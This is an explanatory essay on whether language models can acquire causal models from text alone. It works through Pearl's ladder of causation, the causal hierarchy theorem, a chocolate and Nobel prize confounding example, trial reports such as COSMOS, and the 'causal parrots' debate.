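# Whether language models can learn causal models from text alone

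## What would a language model have to learn to have a causal model?

A causal model describes some part of the world in a way that lets a person or a program work out what would follow a change. A sailor who knows only that a falling barometer and an approaching storm go together can already make decent forecasts. With a causal model, the sailor would also know that pushing the needle down by hand brings no storm. The usual view is that people get this causal knowledge by changing things and watching what happens, sometimes in careful experiments.

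A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. During this training it can't change something in the world and observe the result, but it learns from a great deal of text written by people who have. Researchers disagree about whether this text can give it a causal model or only a large store of causal sentences to repeat. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a fair amount of the disagreement comes from using one word for several different abilities, so the terms need to be defined first.

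### Learning by predicting text

Developers build a language model in two stages. The first is pretraining, which Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Causality for Large Language Models*. The network processes books, websites, academic papers and news, and at each point assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The result is a base model. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and a score for that text guides the next adjustment.

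Pretraining is passive learning, meaning that the model's actions don't affect the text it learns from. A wrong prediction changes the model's parameters but not the text that follows. Reinforcement learning is not passive in this sense, because the scores depend on what the model wrote. An ability that appears only after post-training is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can learn from reading alone.

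A passive learner can learn from other people's interventions as well as from observational data. Observational data are records of what happened when nobody set the variable in question on purpose, such as a register of who smoked and who fell ill. In a clinical trial, doctors choose at random who gets the drug. Someone who later reads the trial report is learning passively, but from an intervention that the doctors carried out.

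Wu and colleagues write that training captures statistical correlations rather than causal relationships. This common doubt about language models is reasonable, but it conflates correlations between words with correlations between things. A model that has learned which words tend to follow "the patients who received the drug by lot" has learned a correlation in text and also something about what the drug does.

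One proposal for designing AI systems assumes that a learner can get a good world model from recorded observations. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it, because they regard highly capable agents as dangerous. Its core is a world model, which they would train by a Bayesian method, and they hold that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, are more doubtful about learning from a record. They argue that reading an encyclopedia article does not give the understanding that learning from physical measurements does. They point to manipulating the system as the way to tell real causes from mere correlation, citing the statistician Paul Holland's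 1986 motto, "No causation without manipulation". The motto requires only that somebody manipulate the system, and much of the dispute is about whether the learner has to do it.

### Chocolate and Nobel prizes

In 2012 Franz Messerli published data showing that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth probably explains this better than chocolate does, since rich countries can afford both chocolate and research. A common cause like this, which makes two things go together though neither causes the other, is called a confounder.

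Zečević and colleagues turn the case into a toy model that one can calculate by hand. Toss three fair coins for each country. The coin E3 settles whether the country is rich, and the coins E1 and E2 stand for everything else that bears on chocolate and on prizes respectively. Then:

- chocolate consumption X is high (X = 1) if E3 and E1 both come up 1, and low (X = 0) otherwise;
- Nobel prizes Y are many (Y = 1) if E3 and E2 both come up 1, and few (Y = 0) otherwise.

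This is already a complete structural causal model, or SCM. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines an SCM as four things: background variables that the model does not explain (the coins), variables that it does explain (chocolate and prizes), a function that sets each explained variable's value from its causes and the background variables (the two rules above), and a probability distribution over the background variables (fair and independent tosses). A causal graph keeps only which variables depend on which. Here it has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, and no arrow between chocolate and prizes.

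Suppose we collect data on 80 countries and the coins fall exactly in proportion to their probabilities. Forty countries are rich, and 20 of those have high chocolate consumption. High-chocolate countries are always rich, so they need only E2 to come up to have many prizes, and ten of them do. Among the 60 low-chocolate countries, ten have many prizes. So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1/2 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 1/6, which makes chocolate consumption a useful predictor of which countries win many prizes.

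The notation do(X = 1) stands for an intervention that sets X to 1 from outside, regardless of what normally determines it, such as forcing a country to eat a lot of chocolate. To calculate its effect, we replace the rule for X with X = 1, leave everything else as it was and toss the coins again. The rule for prizes does not include X, so a country still needs both E3 and E2, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4, the same share as among all 80 countries before the intervention. The high-chocolate countries did better in the data because they were rich, and giving a country chocolate does not make it rich.

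Someone who has only the table of 80 countries cannot know any of this. In a rival model, chocolate does cause prizes. A quarter of countries have high consumption by chance, and a country then has many prizes with probability 1/2 if its consumption is high and 1/6 if it is low. This gives the same table: ten countries with both, ten with chocolate only, ten with prizes only, and fifty with neither. But under do(X = 1), this model predicts many prizes with probability 1/2. A model in which prizes cause chocolate consumption, with the same probabilities, also produces the table. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, both causal directions explain the data equally well for any two correlated variables.

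| Quantity | Wealth causes both | Chocolate causes prizes | Prizes cause chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with many prizes, all countries | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Share with many prizes, high-chocolate countries | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share with many prizes, low-chocolate countries | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Share with many prizes after do(chocolate high) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Share with high chocolate after do(prizes many) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

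Data from more countries would not help, since it would only make the estimates of 1/2 and 1/6 more exact, and the three models already agree on those. Adding a column for wealth might help. A statistician would then notice that half of the rich countries have many prizes whether they eat much chocolate or little, which counts against a direct effect of chocolate. But the larger table is equally consistent with a world in which chocolate makes countries rich and wealth brings prizes, and in that world do(X = 1) again gives 1/2. Nobody believes in such a world, but the table does not contain the reason for rejecting it.

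Confounding can make a harmful drug look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. Survival would be 25 per cent if everybody took the drug and 40 per cent if nobody did. The doctors in the example prescribe the drug mostly to people with a symptom that only naturally resistant patients show. Resistant patients survive on the drug and nobody else does. A health minister who based policy on these records would therefore do harm, even with a model that used them to predict survival perfectly.

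### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. First-rung questions are about what we observe, such as how likely a country with high chocolate consumption is to have many prizes. Second-rung questions are about what would happen if someone intervened, for example by introducing a policy of free chocolate or taking an aspirin for a headache. Third-rung questions are counterfactuals, which are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

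A fully specified SCM determines the answers to questions on all three rungs. Suppose a country has high chocolate consumption and many prizes. Would it still have had many prizes if its consumption had been low? If wealth causes both, the answer is yes, with certainty. If chocolate causes prizes, the probabilities given so far (1/2 with high consumption, 1/6 with low) don't determine the answer, because they are not yet an equation. In one possible version, each country is assigned a single random number between 0 and 1, and wins many prizes if the number is below 1/2 with high consumption or below 1/6 with low. A country that won many prizes with high consumption then has a 1/3 chance of having won many without it. In another version, whether a country would win many prizes with high consumption is independent of whether it would with low consumption, so the chance is 1/6. The two versions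 agree on all observational data and on the result of every possible experiment.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem with the 80 countries is a general one. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level *collapses* to a lower one, for a given SCM, if every other SCM that agrees with it on all the lower-level questions also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. If the level of interventions collapsed to the level of correlations, for example, one could work out the effects of interventions from correlations alone. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that collapse almost never happens, in the sense that the SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being one of them.

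For every SCM, not just almost every one, there is another with the same observational data (the first rung) but different effects of interventions (the second). If the variables in the original are correlated, the other model can have a single hidden cause that drives them all, with none affecting the others. If they are not correlated, the other model can include an effect that the data do not show. In one example, treatment and recovery look like two independent coin tosses, as they would if the treatment did nothing. The same data also fit a model in which treating everyone would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4, because the people whom the treatment would help never take it.

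Bareinboim and colleagues state that no amount of data or computing power carries a learner from a lower level of the causal hierarchy to a higher one. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies this gap for a specially built family of systems with n variables. A description of constant length can cover all the observational answers, while the interventional answers need an amount of information that grows with the square of n. The paper concludes only that training a language model on observational prediction alone need not produce competence about interventions in the worst cases.

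The theorem holds only for a learner who adds no causal assumptions to the data, a condition people tend to drop when they quote it. If the statistician assumes that wealth is a common cause and that no arrow runs between chocolate and prizes, the answer 1/4 follows from the table. Other assumptions restrict the form of the equations or the distribution of the random errors, and some of these are enough to tell X → Y from Y → X. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes researchers as ordinarily working in a smaller part of the full space of causal models, which their assumptions mark out. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the subject as the science of the consequences of interventions, which requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

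The theorem does not rule out learning a causal model from text, because the text that language models read includes people's assumptions, their arguments about confounders and their reports of experiments. It would rule this out if the text were only a long table of chocolate and prizes. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he said were beyond learning systems that work by association. He later changed his mind, and in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold for language models, since "text may contain information on levels two and three". Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem, and use it to define a meta SCM, an SCM whose ordinary observational data contain the answers to interventional questions about another SCM. The theorem gives no reason to think that any actual model has made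 good use of this loophole.

### A model or a list of answers

Zečević and colleagues observe that language models specify no structural equations, and they count this against calling the models causal. This is weak evidence on its own, because a network could give the same answers as the equations without storing them in that form. It seems better to judge a model by its answers about interventions. On the interventionist account of causation, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits to the philosopher James Woodward, causal claims are claims about what happens under interventions, so it would be hard to deny that a system had a causal model if it got all of those claims right.

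Zečević and colleagues at one point use a very lenient standard, by which a machine learning model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever that answer came from. A model can meet this standard for one question by memorising one sentence. Most people would expect a causal model to answer far more questions than that. With n variables that take two values each, there are 3ⁿ possible interventions, since an experimenter can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1 (the count includes leaving them all alone). Two variables give 9 interventions, and ten give 59,049. For nearly any ten variables of interest, people have tried and reported only a handful of these, so a list of reported results would leave out almost all of them. A structural causal model (SCM) covers the whole range with ten equations and a probability distribution.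 A language model that did well across such a range, on combinations that no author had described, would need something more compact than a list.

Pearl's remarks in the interview with Mackenzie suggest two tests. The first is whether a model can transfer what it has learned to a new problem with the same causal structure. Pearl had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner and two riflemen who fire on the same signal: would the prisoner have lived if one of them had held his fire? With prompting, it gave an excellent answer, but Pearl maintained that it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He was judging a chatbot of 2023, and later models may well do better, but the test is still sensible. The second test is whether a learner can infer the effects of actions it has not tried, including combinations of actions it has tried only separately. A program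 that learns chess by reinforcement learning tries out moves, so it trains on real interventions. Pearl nevertheless put such programs only at "level one and three-fourths", because he thinks they cannot make these inferences. If he is right, acting does not by itself produce a causal model either, since a learner can come away from its own experiments with only a list of facts, just as it can from text.

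### Recall, derivation and discovery

When a language model answers a causal question correctly, it may have done any of three things, and each requires different evidence to establish.

*Causal recall* is giving a causal fact that the training text states. For example, a model could recall from a Wikipedia article that temperature falls with altitude. Asking a model questions is enough to show that it can recall, but it is harder to show that a given right answer was *only* recall. That requires some evidence that the answer depends on the text, such as the model reproducing the source or failing on similar questions whose answers were published after its training ended.

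*Causal derivation* is working out a causal conclusion from premises that the question supplies. Doing the chocolate calculation from the three coins and the two rules is an example. A test of derivation has to prevent a model from relying on memory, and researchers usually try to do this with invented terms or with premises that contradict common knowledge. Zečević and colleagues did both. They asked about causal chains among things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and they replaced one link in a chain from rising temperatures to melting poles to rising seas with "people walking faster". Such a test also needs enough questions whose right answer is no. On one of their question sets, a model that always answered yes would have scored 75 per cent.

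*Causal discovery* is finding a causal relation from data or experiments when no text states it. Showing that a language model can do this requires the strongest evidence. The relation must be absent from the training text, either because nobody knew it or because the experimenter invented the system, and the model's answer must depend on the data. A simple way to check the second condition is to change the numbers but keep the variable names. If the conclusion stays the same when it should change, the model did not derive it from the numbers.

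Some cases fit none of these neatly. A model asked about a new blood-pressure drug might infer that the drug lowers the risk of stroke because older drugs of the same family do. The premises come from the training text rather than the question, and no text states the conclusion. Whether a model can do this reliably is perhaps the most interesting question about learning from reading, and a test that separates only "memorised" from "reasoned" cannot answer it.

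Many papers use "causal discovery" for a different task, in which the experimenter gives the model a list of variable names, such as "smoking" and "lung cancer", often with no data, and asks which causes which. Srivastava and colleagues criticise this practice, in which methods that ignore the observational data appear to beat statistical methods that use them. The benchmark graphs used in these comparisons had been publicly available for decades. In one of their checks, a language model given only the name of a standard dataset, "Cancer", listed every variable in it. Zečević and colleagues classify their own experiment of this type as causal discovery, but say that a model need only recall the right facts to succeed at it.

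Ruling out a memorised graph also doesn't make such a result discovery in the strict sense. *DMCD* (2026) presents a method that combines a language model's reading of variable descriptions with statistical tests. On one dataset, from a simulated chemical plant, the paper tests the method with the descriptions removed and the variables named only X1 to Xn. It concludes that the method had not been recalling the published graph and that it relied on the meaning of the descriptions. The method is useful to an engineer who has good descriptions and little data, but the result mostly measures knowledge that the language model already had from its training text.

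## How can text record what happens when people intervene?

Between April 2016 and March 2018, researchers in the United States randomly assigned 21,442 older people to four groups: one took a cocoa extract and a multivitamin, one took the extract and a placebo, one took the multivitamin and a placebo, and one took two placebos. *Effects of cocoa extract supplementation and multivitamin/multimineral supplements on self-reported fractures* describes the procedure of this trial, known as COSMOS. A smaller study within it, COSMOS-Mind, measured the extract's effect on cognition. Caudle, Espeland and colleagues (2019) explain in *Telephone-Based Cognitive Assessments in a Large, Multisite RCT* that interviewers tested the memory, attention and language of 2,262 participants by telephone at the start and then once a year for three years. The cocoa extract did not help. The review *Dietary Polyphenols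 in Non‐Communicable Chronic Diseases* gives the average difference in overall cognition as 0.03 standard deviations.

A lottery decided who got the cocoa extract, so wealth, diet and earlier health had no influence on who received it. The cocoa group's scores are therefore a sample from P(cognition | do(cocoa extract)). Writing the scores down does not change how they were produced, so a text that reports them still contains interventional data.

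A language model that reads many reports in which researchers assigned a treatment can likewise learn which outcomes tend to follow descriptions of that assignment. To predict the reported outcomes well, it has to match how often they occurred in the trials, and those frequencies are estimates of P(outcome | do(treatment)). It can learn them by ordinary statistical means. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to learners whose data contain no interventions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) also argues that passive data can teach a good deal when they include the results of experiments.

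### Trials, logs and explanations

Everyday records of what somebody did and what happened next are probably much more common than trial reports. Examples include a recipe with readers' comments, a mechanic's repair note, and a programmer's description of the change that stopped a crash. *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (2024) presents NATURAL, a method that uses language models to estimate a drug's average effect from Reddit posts. In these posts, people describe the drugs they took, how they responded and what side effects they had, often along with their age and sex. They took a drug because a doctor prescribed it or because they hoped it would help, rather than being assigned it at random.

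People also write down causal conclusions directly. The review *Cocoa polyphenols in brain health* proposes that cocoa affects the brain through two proteins, BDNF, which helps nerve cells grow, and CREB, which switches genes on. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) treats sentences in science textbooks as interventional claims, and gives the example "clamping X₂ breaks the spurious correlation between X₁ and X₃". Ordinary prose also contains counterfactuals. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Tiehen quotes one from a 2023 essay by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors: "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity."

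A statement like this gives the reader part of the author's existing causal model, along with any mistakes in it, rather than a sample from a distribution. The cocoa mechanism may be one such mistake, since the same review describes the human evidence as mixed. In one trial, 415 mg of cocoa flavanols had no significant effect on attention or working memory in young adults.

On the other hand, explanations can contain answers to counterfactual questions that no trial report can settle. Two models can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still imply different answers to such a question, as the two versions of the chocolate model did. A reader can answer it only by relying on someone's assumptions about how the world works.

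### Found chocolate and assigned chocolate

Suppose again that wealth causes both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, and that a language model reads many short passages, each about one country. In 90 per cent of the passages, the author describes the country as they found it. In the other 10 per cent, an experimenter set the country's chocolate consumption at random, and the author reports what followed. These proportions are the same for high-chocolate and low-chocolate countries.

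Among countries with high chocolate consumption, half of those that authors only observed have many prizes, compared with a quarter of those assigned to high consumption. Observed countries make up 90% of these countries, so a reader who pools the two groups estimates the share with many prizes as 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.475.

| Share with many prizes | High chocolate | Low chocolate | Difference |
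|---|---|---|---|
| Countries as found | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.33 |
| Countries with assigned chocolate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| All passages together | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.30 |

The experiments barely change this reader's estimate. Chocolate still seems to raise the share of countries with many prizes by 30 percentage points. A reader who conditions on the word "assigned" gets 1/4 in both columns and correctly concludes that chocolate has no effect. Reaching this conclusion doesn't take many passages. Among 100 countries with high assigned consumption, about 25 would have many prizes if wealth is the cause and about 50 if chocolate is, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large.

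The argument therefore requires a learner that tells the two kinds of passage apart. Training on next-word prediction gives a model only a small incentive to do this. Among high-chocolate countries, a model that predicts 1/2 for the found ones and 1/4 for the assigned ones has a lower prediction error than a model that predicts 0.475 for all of them, but only by about 0.017 bits per passage, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A model could gain far more by improving its grammar, and the advantage is even smaller if experiments are rarer than one passage in ten. A model might therefore predict text well without making the distinction, although it must make it to predict text perfectly.

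Authors often say explicitly that they intervened. The COSMOS paper on fractures states that participants "were randomized to 1 of 4 intervention groups" and gives the size of each group. Some passages report assigned and observed quantities together. The paper on the trial's main results, *Effect of cocoa flavanol supplementation for the prevention of cardiovascular disease events*, compares the trial's dose of 500 mg of flavanols a day with an average European intake of 105 mg, which ranges from 84 mg in Sweden to 138 mg in Spain. The researchers chose the dose, while the other figures describe what Europeans happen to eat. A headline about the long lives of chocolate lovers may give no clue about whether anyone assigned them to eat chocolate.

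Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that a language model learns which words make a difference to what follows because it is trained on them in an enormous range of contexts. He compares this to the experimental method, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time to see whether it matters. On this account, a model could learn that "randomly assigned" makes a difference to the words that report an outcome. The comparison seems imperfect, because an experimenter chooses what to vary, whereas writers vary their words for reasons of their own. A word that affects which word comes next also need not correspond to any difference in the world.

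### Pearl's change of mind

Pearl told Mackenzie in September 2023 that he had changed his mind about language models because he realized he had overlooked the possibility that their training text would itself contain causal information. A program could cite that information "without experiencing any of the underlying data". By contrast, he thought that a network trained on data from actual firing squads could not even understand a question about what would have happened if a rifleman had not fired.

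However, he said that ChatGPT itself lacks a causal model because it has no structure into which it can fit new knowledge.

Pearl took a similar position in January 2026, when he said in the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* that language models "summarize world models, authored by people like you and me" instead of discovering those models from data. In his example, developers give a language model doctors' interpretations of hospital data on the effects of treatments, not the data themselves, and the doctors already had a model of the disease. When the host, Sam Harris, asked whether one could put in the data as well, Pearl replied that the limits of the ladder of causation would then apply, since nobody can get causation from correlation.

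He explains how this fits with his mathematics in another interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. He says language models do not violate the restrictions of the ladder, because they receive information from a higher rung, though with the biases of the people who wrote it. His remark in 2023 that the restrictions no longer hold makes the same point, since text does not come only from the lowest rung. He would now test a system by giving it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, offering it some experiments to run, and seeing what it finds. He thinks today's language models would fail without access to articles on the internet.

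Pearl also says that nobody knows how language models summarise all these articles, so it is hard to see how he can be confident that the summary is only a list of conclusions and not a causal model.

### Actions with unwritten reasons

Most people choose their actions based on what they know rather than at random, and they may not write that knowledge down. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game with two boxes to show what can go wrong. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, but a log records only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

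In this log, box 1 always contains a prize when the expert opens it, and so does box 2. Someone who took the log at face value would expect a prize from either box. But a person who does not know where the prize is will find it only half the time:

- P(prize | box 1) = 1
- P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The location of the prize is a confounder, since it affects both the expert's choice and what the chosen box contains.

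The same thing happens with an imperfect expert. Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the best arm changes at random from one game to the next, their numbers imply that a given arm pays out in 55 per cent of the entries where the expert pulled it, but only 35 per cent of the time for someone who pulls it without knowing which arm is best. In their analysis, a longer log does not close this gap, even if it contains every possible sequence of actions and results.

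Ortega and colleagues were mainly concerned with another mistake, in which a model imitates the expert and then treats its own action as evidence. After opening box 1, it infers that the prize must be there, because an expert would have known. They call this self-delusion and distinguish it from the ordinary confounding of observational data. They show three simulated runs with the five arms in which a model made this mistake, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. In three runs where the model treated its own choices as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm. The mistake arises when a model acts, but it depends on a log that would also mislead a model that only reads.

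Unwritten reasons don't confound a properly randomised trial, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In logs, people often record why they acted. For example, a mechanic might note that she replaced a pump because it was leaking. If the log of the two boxes included the expert's knowledge of where the prize was, the confounding would disappear, because a reader who knew the location would make the same prediction whether the expert or the reader opened the box. Ortega and colleagues accept this, and expect the problem to be small for language models wherever the preceding text reveals most of what the writer knew.

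If an expert always opens the right box, a log of their choices doesn't show what happens when somebody opens the wrong one. Even if the log gives the reason for every choice, a reader also needs a record of someone's mistake, or a sentence explaining that the other box held a frog. Text contains many records of this kind, because people often write about their mistakes, especially when they ask for help online.

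How much text can show about the effects of an intervention depends on what else was recorded. Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* cites a study by three economists of church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. According to the economists, drought made people pray, and in Murcia rain tends to follow a long drought anyway. A reader who has only the dates of prayers and rainfall cannot discover this, but one who also knows how long each drought had lasted could compare dry spells of the same length with and without prayers. NATURAL's estimates from Reddit posts similarly depend on the assumption that there is no unobserved confounder, and a post is less likely to include the doctor's private doubts than the patient's age.

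### Missing and false reports

Even a perfectly randomized experiment can mislead readers if some results go unpublished. Suppose experimenters give chocolate to 100 countries, and 25 of them then win many prizes. If journals print all 25 of those reports but only a third of the other 75, half of the 50 published reports describe a country that won many prizes. A reader who uses only the experimental reports will estimate the probability of many prizes as 1/2, the same figure that confounding produced, although the true rate is 1/4. More text selected in the same way will not correct the estimate, and a model that learns to predict what journals print will reproduce their bias.

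The cocoa literature contains conflicting conclusions and some plain errors. *From Cocoa to Chocolate* describes recent trials that found no cognitive benefit, including COSMOS-Mind and an eight-week trial of dark chocolate, but says that most recent reviews have "strongly claimed" a benefit. One of those reviews reported that flavanols improved at least one kind of cognition in 11 of 15 studies. That standard is lenient, since a study that measures many kinds of cognition has many chances to find an improvement in one. The accounts also disagree on the size of COSMOS-Mind. Caudle and colleagues give 2,262 participants, *From Cocoa to Chocolate* gives more than 5,000, and *Dietary Polyphenols in Non‐Communicable Chronic Diseases* gives about 21,442, which is the size of the whole COSMOS trial.

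Errors in the number of participants do little harm here, because both reviews still report that the cocoa extract had no benefit for cognition. A reader with several accounts can also notice that they conflict. Systematic slant is more serious, but people write about that too. They publish papers on publication bias and register trials in advance so that others can see which results never appeared. Someone who knew that journals print only a third of the failures could multiply the 25 printed failures by three and get the right answer of 1/4. It is unclear whether a language model makes such corrections. In the interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl describes these models as an average of the judgments that people put on the internet, and he sees both wisdom and danger in that.

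Human readers of the same journals have the same difficulty, but those who become suspicious can sometimes repeat the experiment.

### Knowledge that other people worked for

Tiehen expects language models eventually to pass Pearl's mini-Turing test, in which a program must answer causal questions about a simple story as well as a three-year-old can. He accepts that text removes the theoretical obstacle to correct causal answers, because although causes may be unobservable, the word "cause" is as easy to observe in a text as the word "red". He thinks that such a model's ability to pass shows a fault in the test. He quotes Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing machine has "no pretensions to originate anything", and objects that the model depends entirely on human minds that can act and imagine, then describe the results in words.

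Tiehen extends the objection in his article on theory of mind. He suggests that a language model learns how the word "pain" goes with the word "crying" without having to infer that an unseen pain causes the crying. He imagines the church in Murcia using a chatbot that produces prayers for rain at suitable moments. In his view, the chatbot would not grasp the difference between prayer causing rain and drought causing both.

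The knowledge came from other people, but the model may still have it, just as a doctor who has never run a trial can know that a drug lowers blood pressure. The suggestion that a model learns only how words go together is more worrying, and right answers about familiar cases don't refute it. Tiehen's own example suggests a better test. Suppose someone in Murcia prays tonight for rain to cancel tomorrow's softball game. A naive reading of the church records implies that the prayer should help, while the economists' explanation implies that it makes no difference. If a model had read both and answered correctly about this game and many other invented cases, it would be odd to insist that it had learned only that prayers and rain go together.

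Tiehen relies on Pearl's older argument, which he sums up with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "No causes in, no causes out". He takes this to mean that a learner must start with causal assumptions that do not come from its training data, and he cites the 2023 interview as evidence that Pearl applies this limit to language models. Pearl does say in the interview that ChatGPT lacks a causal model, but he also concedes that text can supply causal information. Tiehen allows that programmers could get around the limit by giving a system a human-made causal model. Textbooks also contain human-made causal models, and it is not obvious why a learner should need to receive them before training rather than during it.

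### Taking other people's word for it

Much of people's causal knowledge comes from what others tell them, which philosophers call *testimony*. Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have studied a group of smokers. In his conversation with Mackenzie, Pearl compared the new systems to pupils whose teachers cannot experiment and learned what they know from other teachers, who learned it from books. He said that one can learn a lot of causal information this way. But he thought people differ from these systems because they are born with a causal model, or a template for one, which they update as they learn.

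In the later interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl describes a baby in a crib who plays with its toys until it understands that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones do not. Such a child knows what it is to make something happen long before it learns from people or books that germs make people ill. A language model may have to learn this from what people write about trying things, failing and trying something else. Pearl's comparison does not establish that this is impossible.

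People can also check what they hear by questioning the speaker or trying the thing themselves, which a model in pretraining cannot do. But some checks need no experiment. When Pearl was ten, his class was asked how many dunams, a unit of 1,000 square metres, make up a square kilometre. He insisted on a thousand. The other children laughed and the teacher sided with them, but later apologised. Pearl could tell they were wrong without measuring a field, because their answer conflicted with other things he knew. A language model can in principle use the same kind of check, and it has read far more testimony than any person. However, many of those texts repeat one another, so a widely copied mistake will look consistent.

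## Are language models only repeating causal statements?

Zečević and colleagues think that language models do little more than pass on what other people have said. They call a model a causal parrot if it answers causal questions correctly only because it repeats causal statements from its training text. Their paper grew partly out of Pearl's remark on social media that large models are "castles in the air". If he was right, it was puzzling that these models sometimes gave correct causal answers, and the idea of a causal parrot was meant to explain why they did.

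### The octopus and the parrot

The idea predates the name. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with a compliment. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

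Bender and Koller use the story to argue that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, that is, from words unconnected to anything outside language. But the islander's last question is also causal, because it is about what would happen if somebody used the sticks in different ways. The octopus fails partly because the islanders never discussed this over the cable. Language models read far more than two castaways' small talk, including many texts about bears, so we can't infer from the story how they would do. One prediction from the story is that a learner from text will fail in situations the text does not cover.

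*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, describes a language model as a system that strings pieces of language together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Zečević and colleagues add that some of these pieces are causal claims, so such a model can sound as if it understands causes. They also compare their argument to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

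### A variable that holds a causal graph

The variables of an SCM can be causal claims as well as quantities like chocolate consumption. The meta SCM of Zečević and colleagues has causal claims as variables, which is how observational data can provide answers about interventions in another SCM.

Their example uses the world of the three coins, in which wealth (Z) drives both chocolate consumption (X) and Nobel prizes (Y). The meta SCM has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of that world, written as a grid. A 1 in the grid means the variable in that row directly causes the variable in that column.

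| W | Chocolate (X) | Prizes (Y) | Wealth (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate (X) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prizes (Y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wealth (Z) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who has the table of 80 countries and wants to know P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) can't get it from the table alone, because the table fits several causal models, some of which give 1/4 and others 1/2. Now this person observes W, and its row for chocolate contains only zeros. This means that chocolate consumption affects nothing else, so forcing every country to eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share of countries with many prizes at 1/4. Therefore P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 1/4. If W had contained a single arrow, from chocolate to prizes, the answer from the same table would have been 1/2. The person can find the answer without intervening because somebody else did the causal thinking and put the result into W.

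W cannot do this alone because it does not contain the number 1/4, which comes from the data on countries. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general result that neither causal assumptions nor the observational distribution is enough on its own to answer interventional questions. A language model that had read the right graph could still get the number wrong if its estimate of how common Nobel prizes are was inaccurate.

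Zečević and colleagues also argue from the fact that chocolate is not a direct cause of prizes, but that fact alone isn't quite enough. It also holds in the imagined world where chocolate makes countries rich, yet there do(X = 1) gives 1/2. The argument works here because the whole row for chocolate is empty, so chocolate has no indirect effect on prizes either.

Real text contains claims by many authors, some of whom are wrong, rather than a single true grid that everyone can look up. Zečević and colleagues think this explains why models sometimes give correct causal answers and sometimes wrong ones.

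### The conjecture in symbols and in words

The sentence "temperature falls with altitude" has no effect on the right answer to the question "Does altitude affect temperature?", and the question has no effect on the sentence. They go together because both depend on how the atmosphere works. Zečević and colleagues call this a correlation of causal facts, and they conjecture that it lies behind every correct causal answer from a language model. Let Q be questions about interventions in some SCM, let A be their answers as they occur in the observational data of a meta SCM, and let f be the language model's predictive function. Then:

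f(Q) = A ⟺ f(Q) minimises training error

They say that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training data contained the fact and that fact is the best response under the training objective.

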